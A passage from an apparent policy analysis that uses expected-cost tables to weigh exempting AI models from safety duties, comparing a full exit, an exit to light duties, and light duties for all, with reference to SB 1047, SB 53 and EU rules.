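|---|---|---|---|
| None | €90 million | 0.5 | €180 million |
| The exit frees 1 percent of dangerous models | €90 million | 0.1 | €900 million |
| The exit frees 20 percent of dangerous models | €90 million | 2 | €45 million |
| The exit frees only 20 percent of harmless models | €30 million | 0.5 | €60 million |
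| Half of the 40 models are dangerous | €60 million | 1 | €60 million |
| The duties cost €0.5 million per model | €9 million | 0.5 | €18 million |

The result depends most on H and on the share of dangerous models that the exit exempts, and nobody knows either quantity. No regulator has a record of decisions on AI models from which to estimate its error rate.

The average of half a model also leaves out much of the risk. If the errors are independent, there is a 40 percent chance that the exit exempts at least one of the ten dangerous models. If all the decisions rely on the same flawed test, the exit may exempt none for years and then several at once.

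An off-ramp is easier to justify because obviously dangerous models are easier to recognise, so those wrongly exempted will often be borderline cases, with a lower H than the average dangerous model. This doesn't apply when testers fail to bring out a model's dangerous ability.

How strict the exit is can matter as much as whether there is one, because an exit that is too easy can lose more than it gains. Suppose a strict exit frees 30 percent of harmless models and 1 percent of dangerous ones, while a lenient exit frees 90 percent of the harmless models and 20 percent of the dangerous ones. If H is €150 million, the strict exit gains €30 million on balance, the original exit gains €15 million and the lenient one loses €165 million.

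### How light duties change the sum

If the duties cost only €0.5 million per model, an exit saves €9 million and breaks even at €18 million of added harm. But lighter duties presumably also prevent less harm, which lowers H. Lighter duties therefore weaken the case for an exit only if they reduce the cost by a larger proportion than they reduce the protection.

Suppose full duties prevent €100 million of expected harm per dangerous model, and light duties prevent 80 percent of that for a tenth of the cost. An exit from the light duties would not be worth having, because it would save €9 million but add 0.5 × 80 = €40 million of expected harm.

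Light duties for everyone are not automatically the best policy, however, because all ten dangerous models would lose a fifth of their protection.

| Rule, in € millions | Compliance cost | Added expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full duties, no exit | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Full duties, exit from all of them | 110 | 50 | 160 |
| Full duties, exit to light duties | 119 | 10 | 129 |
| Light duties for all | 20 | 200 | 220 |

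On these figures, an exit that leaves the light duties in place costs the least. It saves almost as much as a complete exit and limits the harm from a mistaken exit. SB 1047's exemption was partly of this kind, since exempt developers still had to report some incidents and re-evaluate their models. The EU exit is closer to complete, because the ordinary duties that remain mostly concern documentation and copyright.

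Light duties for all are the cheapest rule if they preserve more than about 90 percent of the protection. In criticizing SB 53, ARI in effect doubts that they preserve that much, because without verification a regulator may not learn that a company's own assessment was wrong.
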